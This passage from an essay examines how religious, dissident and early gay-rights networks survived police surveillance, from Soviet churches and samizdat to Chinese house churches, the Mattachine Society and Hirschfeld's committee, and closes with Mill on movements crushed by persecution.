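The Greek Catholics and the Baptists disagreed about priests and sacraments, but they kept worship going in similar ways. They began by meeting in small groups. Greek Catholics usually celebrated the liturgy at night in someone's home, with the doors locked and the curtains drawn, and between a few and several dozen people attended. The priest often wore only a stole, which he could hide quickly in a raid, and sometimes did without the usual vessels. Nuns, who lived in groups of three or four, arranged the time and place, brought what the priest needed and kept consecrated bread in their homes.

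Underground churches also had to replace leaders faster than the police could remove them. Greek Catholics need bishops to ordain priests, so they trained candidates in secret seminaries and secretly ordained fifteen bishops between 1945 and 1989. Baptists and Mennonites, a related Protestant group, could simply let someone else preach. Klippenstein's *An Unforgotten Past* draws on émigrés' memoirs to describe a Baptist congregation in Tashkent. The authorities closed it in 1933 and arrested fifteen men, but the group kept going under new leaders. A young man took over the youth group the next year, and by January 1937 the congregation had elected a new presbyter. Two months later the police again arrested many of its leaders.

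Where believers had few books, they relied on memory and copying. After the war, two elderly preachers visited a labour camp at Orsk, in the southern Urals, where they told Bible stories and taught the women hymns. In some villages that had a church but no priest, Greek Catholics still gathered on Sundays and sang the parts of the service they knew, with a chalice and lighted candles on the altar.

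Families kept the faith alive through longer periods without services. The village of Waldheim in Siberia had held none since 1937, but one mother had kept practising her religion at home. In 1951 her son, who had joined a church further north, came back and spoke to the neighbours. Klippenstein reports 79 conversions that night and 120 by the end of the week. One of the converts, Johann Epp, began preaching almost at once. The numbers come from believers' memoirs, but the story shows how quickly a faith can return where a few people have kept practising it in private.

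The Soviet state understood the importance of families. In October 1974 a court in Vladivostok heard a divorce case between two marine biologists. The husband, a Communist Party member, wanted custody because his wife, Svetlana Vardapetyan, was a Baptist who read Bible stories to their oldest child. Colleagues called her a religious fanatic, and one witness testified that the boy thanked God after meals. She refused to tell the judge who led her congregation or who had given her religious literature. The court gave all three children to their father. The evidence about what she taught her son came from people who knew the family, not from bugging the home.

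Informers were a danger to all these arrangements, even when they had little to report. If the KGB summoned some Greek Catholic priests and not others, people began to suspect the ones it had left alone of informing. In Poland, where the Catholic Church remained legal, the secret police recruited informers among the clergy. The political scientists Monika Nalepa and Grigore Pop-Eleches have studied this as an example of how authoritarian governments infiltrate organisations. Unlike a microphone, an informer inside a church can influence its decisions as well as report them.

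These methods work best for beliefs that people already share. A mother knows which prayers to teach, a congregation can sing a hymn it learned decades ago, and a new preacher can repeat what the old one said. People working out a new moral view need to argue with one another, change their minds and meet people outside their own families, all of which is harder in secret meetings of a dozen trusted friends. The Soviet churches therefore show that a condemned community can last for decades under heavy surveillance, but not that a new moral view could arise there. Early Christianity is better evidence on that point because it was new and won over strangers, but it grew under a government that had decided not to search for Christians.

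### China's unregistered churches

Chinese law requires churches to register with the state and accept its supervision. Many Protestants refuse and meet in what they call house churches, some of which grew into large urban congregations that worshipped fairly openly. Early Rain Covenant Church in Chengdu was one of the best known. Police raided it in December 2018, and a year later a court sentenced its pastor, Wang Yi, to nine years in prison for illegal business activity and inciting subversion.

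In 2018 officials told Zion Church in Beijing to install surveillance cameras in its rented hall, and they shut the church down after it refused. A camera can replace the officer who used to watch a church's door, and with face recognition it can also identify everyone who comes in. Zion responded by moving its services online and organising members into small groups in many cities. This made the church much harder to shut down by closing a building, but it also made the church dependent on networks that the state controls. Since March 2022, China has required a licence to publish religious content online and has allowed only licensed organisations to preach online, using their own sites and apps.

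In October 2025 police detained Zion's founder, Jin Mingri, also known as Ezra Jin, and other leaders in several cities. CSW's *A year after the Zion 8 were formally arrested* (2026) lists eight leaders whom police in Beihai, in southern China, formally arrested the next month. These eight and ten others faced accusations of illegally using information networks. The authorities based the charge on the church's move online, which had helped it survive the loss of its hall.

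Jin spent nearly nine months in prison. The authorities released him in July 2026, less than two months after President Trump raised his case, according to Ecumenical News' *Chinese authorities have released underground church figure Jin Mingri from prison*, and he joined his family in the United States. Prosecutors filed charges against the other eight the same month without telling their lawyers. ChinaAid's *China lifts bail restrictions on 4 Zion Church members; 8 remain detained* (2026) reports that the authorities lifted bail restrictions on four other members on 10 November, while the eight were still in detention awaiting trial.

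Other churches face different charges. In Xi'an, prosecutors accuse three leaders of the Light of Zion Church of fraud for accepting offerings from their congregation. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026) reports that the case lists 235 supposed victims, and that the pastor's family says the police threatened members into saying their gifts were obtained by fraud. Two of the leaders went on trial in November 2026, with hundreds of police around the courthouse for the pastor's hearing. In Shenyang, a pastor and three members of another fellowship were due in court on 23 and 24 November on "cult" charges, more than 16 months after police began arresting members, according to ChinaAid's *Chinese pastor, 3 church members face trial after lengthy detentions* (2026).

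These prosecutions have mostly targeted leaders, although the state could identify many more people. Phones make this easier because payments, group chats and location records can connect members without an informer. The Soviet churches could replace an arrested preacher partly because the police needed time to work out who had taken over. If a church meets and organises online, the police may identify the new leader in days rather than months, which would leave that leader much less time to train a successor.

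## How did samizdat survive the KGB?

The Soviet churches mostly passed on beliefs that their members already held. Samizdat, or uncensored writing, also spread new ones, and in the 1960s a movement for legal and human rights grew around it. Samizdat is therefore a better test of whether an unfamiliar moral view can spread under heavy surveillance. The KGB never stopped people from copying it, but by 1983 it had broken the movement.

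### From typewriter to radio

Samizdat typists put carbon paper between sheets of very thin paper, wound the stack into an ordinary typewriter and hit the keys hard. Most were women, and one remembered ending up with shoulders like a lumberjack's. A stack usually gave about six copies and sometimes as many as twelve, though the lower ones were faint. Typists gave the copies to people they trusted, who had to type more in return for reading a forbidden text. The historian Benjamin Nathans, who wrote *To the Success of Our Hopeless Cause* (2024), compared this to a chain letter in *The Long Shadow of Soviet Dissent*, a conversation with Jordan Schneider.

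Diplomats, journalists and other visitors carried some copies abroad. Western publishers printed a few of these texts in pocket-sized Russian editions, which travellers smuggled back to the Soviet Union. Foreign stations such as Radio Liberty and the BBC also read them on shortwave, sometimes within days of a journalist receiving the typescript, according to *Moscow's rights-defenders* (Edele, 2025).

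Far more people heard samizdat on the radio than held a typed copy. Nobody could count the listeners, but Nathans thinks, based on diaries and memoirs, that there were millions and probably tens of millions. A listener had nothing at home for the police to find except a radio. The stations were also outside Soviet jurisdiction, as Garrison's press had been outside Georgia's, so the government could do little except jam them.

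### An illustration: how many copies must the police seize?

Suppose each typing yields c copies and readers retype a share r of them. Each copy then leads, on average, to c × r new ones, so circulation grows as long as c × r is greater than 1. If the police seize a share s of the copies before anyone can retype them, circulation grows only if c × r × (1 − s) is still greater than 1.

The editors of the best-known samizdat periodical typed one top copy and five carbons at a time, according to *The "Chronicle" in Russian*, so c = 6 is realistic. Nobody knows r. If it was one third, each copy led to two more on average, and the police had to seize more than half of all copies to stop the growth. The table starts with a single typing and counts every copy typed over ten rounds, including those the police seize.

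| Share seized | New copies per copy | Copies typed in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6,138 |
| A quarter | 1.5 | 680 |
| Half | 1 | 60 |
| Three fifths | 0.8 | 27 |

Seizing a quarter of the copies would have taken an enormous number of searches and still left a growing readership. The KGB carried out thousands of apartment searches, perhaps tens of thousands, but Nathans thinks it had no hope of destroying all samizdat that way. Fear, however, could shrink circulation without any seizures if it made readers nervous enough to retype fewer than one copy in six.

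The calculation treats seizures as independent, but a search of one flat could remove a typist, her typewriter and a whole pile of copies. Arresting her also prevented every later text she would have typed. The calculation ignores the fact that readers eventually ran out of friends who had not seen a text. It also leaves out factors that helped samizdat survive. One copy could serve dozens of people without retyping, and a foreign broadcast could revive a text after the police had found every copy in the country. Finally, the formula describes only how a finished text spreads. A periodical needs somebody to produce the next issue, and the KGB had more success in preventing that.

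### The *Chronicle of Current Events*

The *Chronicle of Current Events*, the underground bulletin that later reported the raids on the Baptist presses, covered arrests, trials and searches that Soviet newspapers ignored. Its first issue is dated 30 April 1968. Only six weeks later, on 11 June, the KGB told the party leadership, in a memorandum published by Bukovsky Archives as *A Chronicle of Current Events (11 June 1968)* (2016), that Pavel Litvinov, Natalya Gorbanevskaya and Pyotr Yakir were preparing and distributing the bulletin. Gorbanevskaya, a poet, nevertheless went on editing it until her arrest in December 1969.

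The *Chronicle*'s editors printed neither their names nor an address. A reader with news passed it to the person who had supplied their copy, who passed it to their own supplier, and so on back to the editors. In the fifth issue, which the bulletin's online archive reproduces in *Human Rights Year continues* (2013), the editors warned readers not to trace the chain themselves, because others would take them for police informers. Most people in the chain could therefore betray only the few they dealt with directly. News still travelled well enough that the *Chronicle* gradually began to cover distant regions and religious and national groups that had little contact with Moscow.

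By the autumn of 1972 the editors had put out 27 issues. That year the KGB arrested Yakir and Viktor Krasin, another prominent dissident. Both had survived Stalin's camps. Yakir began to cooperate with his interrogators. *Case 24 (part one)* (2013) reports that he declared every new issue would lengthen his and Krasin's sentences and lead to more arrests. The investigators confirmed the threat of arrests and added that the people arrested would not necessarily be those who had produced the issue.

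This let the KGB punish the editors without finding them. It only had to notice that a new issue had appeared, and could then arrest anyone it already suspected of handling an earlier one. Changing typists or hiding places would not have prevented these arrests. The editors stopped publishing, and later explained in *To readers of the "Chronicle"* (2013) that they had faced decisions that would affect other people.

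The bulletin resumed in May 1974 with three back issues covering the missing months. The Baltimore Sun's *Dissident newsletter defies Soviet police* (1974) reports that a fourth reached Moscow readers on 22 May, two weeks after the first. By 6 June, Radio Liberty had prepared a programme on issue 28 for Soviet listeners, which survives in Blinken OSA Archivum's *Letters And Documents* (1974). This time three dissidents, Tatyana Velikanova, Sergei Kovalev and Tatyana Khodorovich, publicly took responsibility for distributing the bulletin. The KGB arrested Kovalev that December, but others kept the bulletin going for eight more years.

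The *Chronicle* reached issue 65. The KGB confiscated issue 59 in 1980, just before it was ready, and kept the last issue from circulating in 1983, so 63 issues reached readers.

### What the KGB knew and what it did

In July 1967, soon after Yuri Andropov became its chairman, the KGB created a Fifth Directorate to fight what it called ideological subversion. Its officers dealt with dissent among writers, scholars, students, religious believers and national minorities.

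Andropov's December 1970 report to the party leadership, translated in *KGB report about samizdat* (2014), shows how much the KGB had learned. He wrote that samizdat had changed within five years from mostly fiction to increasingly political writing, and that more than 400 studies and articles on economics, politics and philosophy had appeared since 1965. The KGB had identified about 300 people in Moscow, Leningrad, Kiev and other cities who produced such texts. Andropov said the KGB was prosecuting some people and warning others who had come under their influence. He also asked the party's ideological officials to study why samizdat was appearing and spreading.

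Later the KGB investigated the *Chronicle*'s readership and, Nathans says, compiled lists of tens of thousands of people who created, distributed or merely read samizdat. Its preferred method was *profilaktika*, or prophylactic work, which usually meant calling someone in for a warning, and it did not try to imprison everyone on the lists. In October 1975 Andropov reported the following totals to the party leadership (*31 October 1975, 2743-A*, published by Bukovsky Archives in 2018).

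| | 1967–70 | 1971–74 |
|---|---|---|
| People warned | 58,298 | 63,108 |
| People criminally punished, all KGB cases | 2,456 | 2,423 |
| Of these, for anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda | 381 | 348 |
| People punished after an earlier warning | 100 | 50 |

The KGB warned roughly 25 people for each one it prosecuted. For political speech the ratio was 96 to one. These figures understate the number of dissidents in prison, because courts also used a newer and milder article against "slander" of the Soviet system. In a memorandum to the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, Andropov (1975) counted 1,583 convictions under the two articles combined between 1967 and 1975. Some people who escaped trial ended up in psychiatric hospitals. The Bukovsky Archives' *CPSU and Suppression of Dissent* records that in September 1970 the Politburo decided not to prosecute two young dissidents,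 while doctors were already treating their friend Irina Joffe as a psychiatric patient.

*If You Do Not Change Your Behavior* (Nazrullaeva and Harrison, 2024) uses KGB files from Lithuania to study whom the police warned and why. The targets included people who told subversive jokes, talked too freely when drunk or repeated what they had heard on foreign radio. An officer would invite the person for a conversation, try to find out why they had behaved that way, and expect them to admit their error and promise to improve. The officer did not need to threaten violence, since the KGB could influence the person's employer, landlord or university. Surveillance often began long before this meeting and continued for months or years after it.

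Nazrullaeva and Harrison found that in the 1950s the KGB mostly hoped to re-educate the individual, but by the 1970s it was more concerned with stopping ideas it considered harmful from spreading through the community. In the copying calculation, this meant trying to reduce r. Someone who had just promised an officer to behave was less likely to retype a friend's copy of the *Chronicle*.

Only 150 of the 121,406 people the KGB warned between 1967 and 1974 were later punished, about one in 800. Andropov presented the warnings as a great success, but the number is hard to interpret because many of these people had done nothing worse than complain, and would probably never have committed a political crime even without a warning. Andropov also had reason to impress his superiors.

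He also told the Politburo that between 1971 and 1974 the KGB had used warnings alone to break up 1,839 anti-Soviet groups that were still forming. Some may have been only a few students with a grievance. But if even a small fraction could have become movements, the KGB stopped far more movements than it let grow. The famous dissidents are a poor guide to what surveillance could do, because they were the people whom warnings hadn't stopped.

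Nathans thinks the KGB did not jail the rest partly because Stalin's terror had killed so many Communist officials that their successors were afraid to revive it. The Soviet leaders also wanted to look modern and lawful to the world. Nathans found a transcript in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to the Politburo about a critical article in *The Baltimore Sun*. The gap that protected known dissidents was therefore mostly in enforcement, and the leadership could close it whenever it decided that arrests were worth the risk.

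### Acting in the open

Secrecy could protect writers for years. Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel published satirical fiction abroad under pseudonyms for almost ten years before the KGB identified them. Officers first suspected émigrés. Later they showed classified material to literary scholars at the institute where Sinyavsky worked, and they consulted Sinyavsky about his own case. The KGB arrested both men in September 1965.

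The arrests gave Alexander Volpin, a Moscow mathematician, a chance to try the opposite approach. Volpin had spent time in prison, in a psychiatric hospital and in exile over his poems, and had used some of that time to read the Soviet constitution and the code of criminal procedure. He decided that the laws were fairly good and that citizens should insist that the government obey them. On 5 December 1965, the anniversary of the constitution, he and others held a public meeting in Moscow. They asked only for an open trial for the writers, not for their release.

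Volpin's idea is hard to reconcile with the claim that a new moral view needs forbidden practice. He arrived at it by reading documents the state had published, and even a police force that caught every illegal act would not have stopped him from reading them. Official pressure also created some dissidents. Nathans describes loyal citizens whom the KGB asked to report on their friends. Most adjusted, but a few found it morally impossible, and some of those joined the movement.

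After the trial of Sinyavsky and Daniel in 1966, people began signing petitions with their real names. They asked only that the state follow its own laws, so prosecutors found it harder to portray them as conspirators, and an informer could add little to what they had already told the authorities. Signing also changed the signers. The writer Andrei Amalrik disliked collective action too much to sign anything himself, but according to *Chain Reactions* (David-Fox, 2025), he saw signing as a step towards freeing oneself. The mathematician Vladimir Albrekht wrote a manual on what to say, and what to leave out, when the KGB called someone in as a witness.

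The state won convictions at the trials but made the defendants into martyrs. The wives of Sinyavsky and Daniel took notes in court, and their transcript circulated in samizdat alongside the Soviet press reports, making those reports look absurd. Nathans later found the official transcript in Sinyavsky's KGB file and judged the wives' version about 95 per cent accurate. He told Popp in *And Yet, They Persisted* that the KGB responded by relying less on courts and more on punishments outside the law. Dissidents lost their jobs, were forced into exile or saw their relatives' careers ruined.

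Openness never completely replaced secrecy. People signed letters in their own names, but the typing, the storage of texts and most of the editing stayed hidden. Signing identified people to the KGB, and many lost their careers for it, which limited how many would sign. Only about a thousand people signed the Moscow dissidents' letters. The Crimean Tatars, who had developed many of the same methods earlier, collected 120,000 signatures on one appeal in 1966. Stalin had deported them from their homeland, a grievance that almost every family shared.

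The need for trust also limited the movement's spread. People who risked prison together preferred to work with close friends and were wary of strangers. Volpin judged a demonstration partly by whether he saw anyone there he did not know.

### Broken by 1983

In the mid-1970s the dissidents turned to Western governments and journalists for support. The Soviet Union had signed the Helsinki Accords of 1975, which included human rights commitments, and dissidents in Moscow, Kyiv, Vilnius and other cities set up groups to record violations. This brought them more attention than any appeal to Soviet law, but it also involved them in relations between the superpowers, and the KGB responded with a new wave of arrests. Nathans considers the movement destroyed by about 1982. Nobody revived the *Chronicle* after the KGB arrested its last editor, Yury Shikhanovich, in November 1983.

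The leadership's willingness to accept the damage abroad seems to have been decisive, rather than better surveillance. The KGB had identified the *Chronicle*'s founders within weeks in 1968. The core of the movement probably never exceeded a thousand people in a country of 250 million, and the state could easily arrest the most active of them once the leadership accepted that damage. The dissidents had little popular support to replace the people they lost, and many citizens believed the official claim that the dissidents worked for the West.

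Edele points out that copying continued after the arrests, and the texts had already reached far more people than the movement had. When Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms a few years later, he took up glasnost, or openness, the word Volpin had used for his 1965 meeting. Nathans thinks the dissidents helped drain the Soviet system of legitimacy, though he gives more weight to its economic failure.

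Poland's underground publishers fared better against similar police. From 1977 the publishing house NOWa and others used duplicators, and later offset presses, to print books and periodicals in the thousands. A press is easier to seize than a typewriter and needs far more paper and ink. But it can print a large edition without readers having to retype anything, so frightening readers does less to limit circulation.

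The Polish publishers could also draw on a mass movement. The independent trade union Solidarity had nearly ten million members when the government imposed martial law in December 1981. The police interned thousands of activists and raided print shops, yet within months the underground weekly *Tygodnik Mazowsze* was appearing in Warsaw, and its print runs later reached tens of thousands of copies. By Mill's test the heretics were too numerous to suppress, and new printers replaced those the police caught.

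## How did early gay-rights networks survive?

The Mattachine Society, the first lasting gay-rights organisation in the United States, began with five men who met in Los Angeles in November 1950. They had almost no sympathisers to draw on, whereas Poland's underground printers had millions. Their movement is the example most often used in the argument about surveillance. Much of the American record fits Schneier's account, in which a movement starts in private and later goes public, although the FBI learned the names of many people in the movement early on. An older movement in Germany fits less well because it developed in public.

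### What exposure cost

Sodomy laws applied in private homes, but police could rarely see inside. They made many of their arrests in parks, bars and public toilets, often by sending a plain-clothes officer to wait for a proposition. In a questionnaire described by Hughes (2018), Mattachine asked Los Angeles politicians whether they approved of arrest quotas, police decoys and the confiscation of address books, which could give police the names of an arrested man's friends.

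In Washington, an arrested man could usually forfeit $25 and go home without appearing in court. *These People Are Frightened to Death* (Adkins, 2016) describes how Senate investigators helped end this in 1950. Judges began to demand $300 in cash or a $500 bond, which forced men to come to court. The government also began to connect its records. That April, according to OutHistory's *FBI and Homosexuality*, the FBI sent the White House, the Civil Service Commission and the armed forces a list of 393 alleged federal employees whom Washington police had arrested since 1947. In May it told police across the country to note federal employment on arrest fingerprint cards, so a man arrested in California could lose his job in Washington. One Senate investigator found two more names at a single agency by checking its staff against police files.

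In April 1953, President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 made "sexual perversion" grounds for dismissal from any federal job. According to Adkins, historians estimate that between 5,000 and tens of thousands of gay workers lost their jobs from the late 1940s through the 1960s. Elias (2016) writes that the FBI's "Sex Deviates" file grew to nearly 350,000 pages before officials destroyed most of it in the late 1970s.

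Officials could not detect homosexuality directly. Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked the surgeon general whether there was a quick test for it, like an X-ray, and he told her there was not. The government depended on arrests, informers and gossip, so people who avoided the police and confided in nobody were fairly safe but isolated.

That isolation made public opinion harder to change. In 1948, Alfred Kinsey reported in a bestselling book that same-sex experiences were relatively common among Americans. Popitz's theory predicts that such news should weaken a norm, but Adkins finds that official repression increased in many places. She thinks this was partly because almost no gay people were open about their sexuality, so readers did not knowingly have a gay friend or colleague. The hunt for Communists and a panic about sex crimes also hardened attitudes then, so Kinsey's book is not a good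 test of the theory.

### Hay's secret society

Harry Hay, a Communist who taught music history, first heard of a gay organisation in 1930, when an older lover told him about the Society for Human Rights as a warning. The lover had heard the story from a former member. Henry Gerber had founded the society in Chicago in 1924, but police arrested him and others the next year, and the group collapsed. Historians who study surviving movements can easily miss failures like this one.

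In *Harry Hay*, Katz records Hay's account of trying to organize gay men. Hay wrote his first prospectus in August 1948 but made no progress for two years. The gay men he knew would join only if respectable sponsors lent their names, and the sponsors wanted to see a working group first. In the late summer of 1950, Hay and the designer Rudi Gernreich took a petition against the Korean War to a gay beach in Santa Monica, where they also talked about the government's purges of gay employees. Men signed the petition, though the country was at war, and agreed that somebody should do something about the purges, but they could think of nothing to do that would not expose them.

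Hay designed an organisation that people could join without exposing themselves. He divided it into separate underground guilds so that no group could identify all the other members. He took the design from eighteenth-century Freemasons and from the Communist Party of the 1930s. Members swore secrecy, and many used pseudonyms. The founders formed the highest of five levels, the Fifth Order, and stayed anonymous even to most members. Workers World, a socialist newspaper, reports that the founders had promised one another that they would invoke the Fifth Amendment if questioned. The society's public address was the home of Hay's mother. Newcomers started in discussion groups where nobody had to say whether they were gay.

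These discussions helped members form a new view of themselves. In his prospectus of July 1950, Hay had already called gay people a minority, but he also referred to their "physiological and psychological handicaps". In its statement of purposes, written the following April, the society instead looked forward to an "ethical homosexual culture" like those of Black, Mexican and Jewish Americans. Notes from a group that Hay chaired that autumn describe homosexuals as "lone wolves" because of fear, and express the hope that research would one day show how much they had in common. The *New York Times* obituary of Hay, quoted by Making Gay History, credits him with planting the idea that gay Americans were an oppressed cultural minority. Few people could have developed that idea together in 1950 if attending a meeting had meant losing their jobs.

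The society nevertheless grew fastest after one founder, Dale Jennings, gave up his secrecy. In the spring of 1952 a Los Angeles vice officer arrested Jennings, claiming that Jennings had solicited him. Most men in this position pleaded guilty and hoped nobody would notice. Jennings told the court he was homosexual but denied the solicitation. All but one juror voted to acquit, and the city dropped the case. Newspapers ignored the trial, so the society publicised it with leaflets and gained new members. By May 1953 the founders estimated they had more than 2,000 members in California.

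### Why the secrecy ended in 1953

The society gave up its secret structure because its members no longer trusted it. On 12 March 1953 Paul Coates, a columnist on the *Los Angeles Mirror*, reported that he could find no record of the Mattachine Foundation's incorporation and could not locate its treasurer. He added that its lawyer had been an unfriendly witness before the House Un-American Activities Committee, which was investigating Communists. The founders thought the column was fairly good publicity and printed 20,000 copies.

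Many members found it alarming. Marilyn Rieger wrote to the foundation on 23 March to ask who made its policy and what their politics were. Hughes recounts that Hay took three weeks to reply, in his mother's name. He assured Rieger that incorporation normally took about a year, but she already had a letter from the state saying that it had no record of the foundation. Chuck Rowland, another founder, had warned Hay the day before Coates's column appeared that they would lose the leadership, and the society's aims with it, unless they reorganised.

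Delegates met in April to write a constitution. Hay remembered 500 people in the hall, but another participant said there were at most 160. The founders, several of whom had been Communists, stepped down because they had heard that a congressional committee was coming to investigate left-wing foundations. The new leaders ran an open, elected organisation that emphasised changing the law and looking respectable. Historians still disagree about whether this change made the society weaker or more effective.

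A structure that hid the leaders from the police also kept members from checking who those leaders were. The Soviet Baptists had less of this problem because they shared a creed and often knew one another's families. Mattachine's recruits were mostly strangers to one another, and at the height of the Red Scare many of them suspected that the secret leadership was a Communist front.

### What informers told the FBI

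The FBI learned a great deal about the movement from people inside it. History News Network's *The FBI’s Long, Horrible War on Gays* describes how David Finn, a prominent Mattachine member, gave agents the society's membership lists, constitution and plans. He wanted to prove the group was free of Communists. The FBI passed the material to the Justice Department for possible prosecutions. Irma Wolf, the editor of the gay magazine *ONE*, identified colleagues who wrote under pseudonyms, probably because she thought cooperating would protect them.

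Yet the FBI did not realise that Hay was Mattachine's main founder. Its agents had watched him closely for years as a Communist, but he kept his two lives strictly apart, so they did not connect what they knew. Software that compared his contacts and movements across both files would probably have found the link quickly.

Even when the FBI had names, it often achieved little. JSTOR Daily reports that within months of *ONE*'s first issue, agents had identified the staff and called them "deviants" and "security risks" in letters to their employers. Most of the employers ignored the letters.

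After 1953, gay-rights groups went on meeting and publishing even though the FBI had their members' names, which suggests that the movement did not have to remain unknown to survive. Sodomy laws punished sexual acts, but they did not make it a crime to join a society or to believe the laws were wrong. The president's power to bar gay people from federal jobs did not extend to ordering private firms to dismiss them.

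The first two years are better evidence for the surveillance argument. The Digital Sexuality Archive's *Mattachine Society FBI Records* describes the records of the FBI's internal security investigation of Mattachine, which dates from 1953. By then the society had already grown from five men to perhaps 2,000 members. If agents had known the founders' plans in November 1950, a few arrests or calls to employers might have ended the society, as arrests had ended Gerber's. We can't be sure, since *ONE*'s staff survived similar pressure.

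The informers' secrecy also helped the networks survive. Members kept coming partly because they did not know that the FBI had their names. If the FBI had announced that it held the membership lists, it could probably have emptied the discussion groups without prosecuting anyone.

### Magazines in the mail

Several Mattachine members helped start *ONE*, a magazine that was far less secretive than the society. It first appeared in January 1953, and its publisher had a public office in downtown Los Angeles. One Institute (2023) estimates sales of 3,000 to 5,000 copies a month. Many contributors used pseudonyms, and subscribers could pay extra for privacy. The October 1954 issue (ONE Magazine, 1954) offered a year's subscription for $2.50, or $3.50 by sealed first-class post, which officials could not normally open without a warrant.

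The Post Office could find *ONE* without opening private letters. According to USC's *ONE Magazine*, the Post Office seized copies in August 1953 but returned them after officials in Washington decided they were not obscene. It then seized the October 1954 issue, and Eric Julber, an unpaid lawyer for the magazine, took the case to court.

The appeal judgment, OpenJurist's *241 F2d 772 One v. K Olesen*, sets out the trial judge's three findings against the issue. He held that the story "Sappho Remembered" was obscene because it was "lustfully stimulating to the homosexual reader". He also objected to the language of a poem, and ruled that an advertisement for a Swiss magazine, *The Circle*, told readers where to obtain obscene material. The appeal court agreed.

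On 13 January 1958, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment against *ONE* in a single paragraph (*One, Incorporated, v. Olesen, Postmaster of Los Angeles*, 1958). It gave no reasons beyond citing *Roth v. United States*, a 1957 decision that judged obscenity by a work's effect on the average person. *ONE* could win this protection because its publisher could sue, whereas no Soviet court would have ordered the KGB to return a confiscated issue of the *Chronicle of Current Events*.

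The Daughters of Bilitis, a lesbian organisation founded in San Francisco in 1955, had a harder time finding readers. Its magazine, *The Ladder*, had 17 paid subscribers when it first went to press in 1956, according to its anniversary issue (1957). Because the group could not advertise openly, it also sent copies to about 200 other people, including psychologists and lawyers whose names it took from the telephone directory. USSO reports 400 subscribers within a year and 1,000 by the mid-1960s, while *Newspapers and Magazines* gives a peak of only 700. These figures leave out the friends and lovers who shared subscribers' copies. The FBI infiltrated this group too, but did not stop the magazine, which lasted until 1972.

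### Kameny and public protest

The Army Map Service fired Franklin Kameny, an astronomer, in 1957 because police in California had arrested him the year before for consensual contact with another man. He appealed as far as the Supreme Court and lost in 1961. That year he co-founded an independent Mattachine Society in Washington. The government had already ended his career, so he risked much less by campaigning under his own name.

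Other members still needed to hide their identities. MuckRock reports that the group's other co-founder, Jack Nichols, used the name "Warren Adkins" in his work because his father was an FBI agent. An informer tried and failed to get the group's membership list for the FBI. Like the Soviet dissidents, the Washington group had a few public figures and a larger number of people who stayed out of sight.

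In 1965 members of the group picketed the White House. Early covers of the *Ladder* often showed cartoons or silhouettes, but in the 1960s, as New York Public Library's *The Ladder* describes, the editors began to print clear photographs of lesbians who were willing to be recognised.

Police surveillance could now help the movement. When gay groups and sympathetic clergy held a fund-raising ball in San Francisco at the start of 1965, police floodlit the entrance and photographed more than 600 guests as they arrived. They also arrested three lawyers and another supporter who tried to stop them from inspecting the hall again. Twenty-five of the city's most prominent lawyers joined the defence, and the judge told the jury to acquit. Such photographs would have frightened most gay people away in 1950, but by 1965 the guests had organisations, lawyers and respectable witnesses on their side.

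The Civil Service Commission dropped its ban on gay employees in 1975, after years of lawsuits and demonstrations. Adkins attributes the later growth in public acceptance to ordinary people's contact with openly gay friends and colleagues. A hidden network could not have provided that contact. The movement needed privacy while its members worked out what they believed and found one another, and court protection once it began to publish. To change public opinion, it needed people who could safely be open about being gay. Weaker punishments would have helped the movement at every stage, but more secrecy would eventually have held it back.

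### Germany's public movement

The German movement began openly. In May 1897 Magnus Hirschfeld, a Berlin doctor, and three others founded the Scientific-Humanitarian Committee to campaign against Paragraph 175, the law that punished sex between men. They collected thousands of signatures from prominent Germans. Berlin's police kept files on gay men but tolerated many of their bars. Hirschfeld opened the Institute for Sexual Science in 1919, and by the end of the 1920s another group, the League for Human Rights, claimed 48,000 members. In 1929 a parliamentary committee backed repealing the ban on sex between consenting men, but the full parliament never passed the repeal.

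Hirschfeld's committee argued its case openly for 36 years while the acts it defended remained illegal. This seriously challenges the claim that a dissenting moral movement must start in private. The committee did depend on a gap in enforcement rather than surveillance, since the police knew where many gay men met and usually left them alone.

In May 1933 Nazi students and stormtroopers looted Magnus Hirschfeld's Institute for Sexual Science in Berlin and burned much of its library. The following year the Gestapo asked police forces across Germany for lists of homosexual men, some of which officers had compiled under earlier, more tolerant governments. In 1935 the regime toughened Paragraph 175, the law against sex between men. German court statistics show that annual convictions rose from about 850 in 1933 to more than 8,000 in 1937. Historians estimate that courts convicted some 50,000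 men under the Nazis, and that between 5,000 and 15,000 went to concentration camps. Police files that had done limited harm under a lenient government became dangerous under a hostile one. They were only one cause of the convictions, since neighbours also denounced men and interrogators forced them to name their partners.

A small part of the movement continued in Switzerland, which legalised sex between adult men in 1942. A Zurich magazine founded in 1932 took the name *Der Kreis* in 1943 and lasted until 1967, with about 2,000 subscribers at its height. The Swiss border protected it from the Gestapo. The advertisement that the American judge ruled unfit for the mail was for this magazine, under its English name, *The Circle*.

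Little of this writing reached Los Angeles in time to help Hay. He told Thompson, in another interview titled *Harry Hay*, that the founders had no literature to start from. Only several years later did they learn from chance visitors that European groups published small magazines. Gerber had founded his Chicago society after seeing the German movement as an American soldier in the early 1920s, but by the time his story reached Hay, it was mainly a warning not to try again.

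## How much did gaps in surveillance matter?

Chicago police ended Henry Gerber's society within a year, and most groups that authorities stop so early leave even less trace. Any conclusion drawn from the movements that survived is therefore subject to selection bias.

Suppose the police identify the members of a hundred new movements early on and destroy ninety-five of the movements. The five that survive will have archives, memoirs and admirers. A historian who studied only those five would find that the police had known about all of them, and might conclude that being known did little harm, even though it was fatal to the other ninety-five. To measure the harm, we would have to count the movements that failed, including those the police never noticed, because plenty of new causes collapse by themselves.

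Police files document some of the failed movements missing from other records, such as Andropov's 1,839 groups. But we can't tell from his total what those groups believed, or how many would have lasted another year if the KGB had ignored them.

### Mill's list of the defeated

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill rejected the idea, which he associated with Samuel Johnson, that truth always wins against persecution. "History teems with instances of truth put down by persecution," he wrote, and he took his examples only from religion. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He named Arnold of Brescia, Fra Dolcino, Savonarola, the Albigensians, the Waldensians, the Lollards and the Hussites. Even after Luther, he argued, persistent persecution rooted out Protestantism in Spain, Italy, Flanders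 and the Austrian empire, and would probably have done so in England if Queen Mary had lived or Queen Elizabeth had died. He argued that Christianity survived in Rome because the persecutions were short and far apart, which left Christians long periods to win converts.

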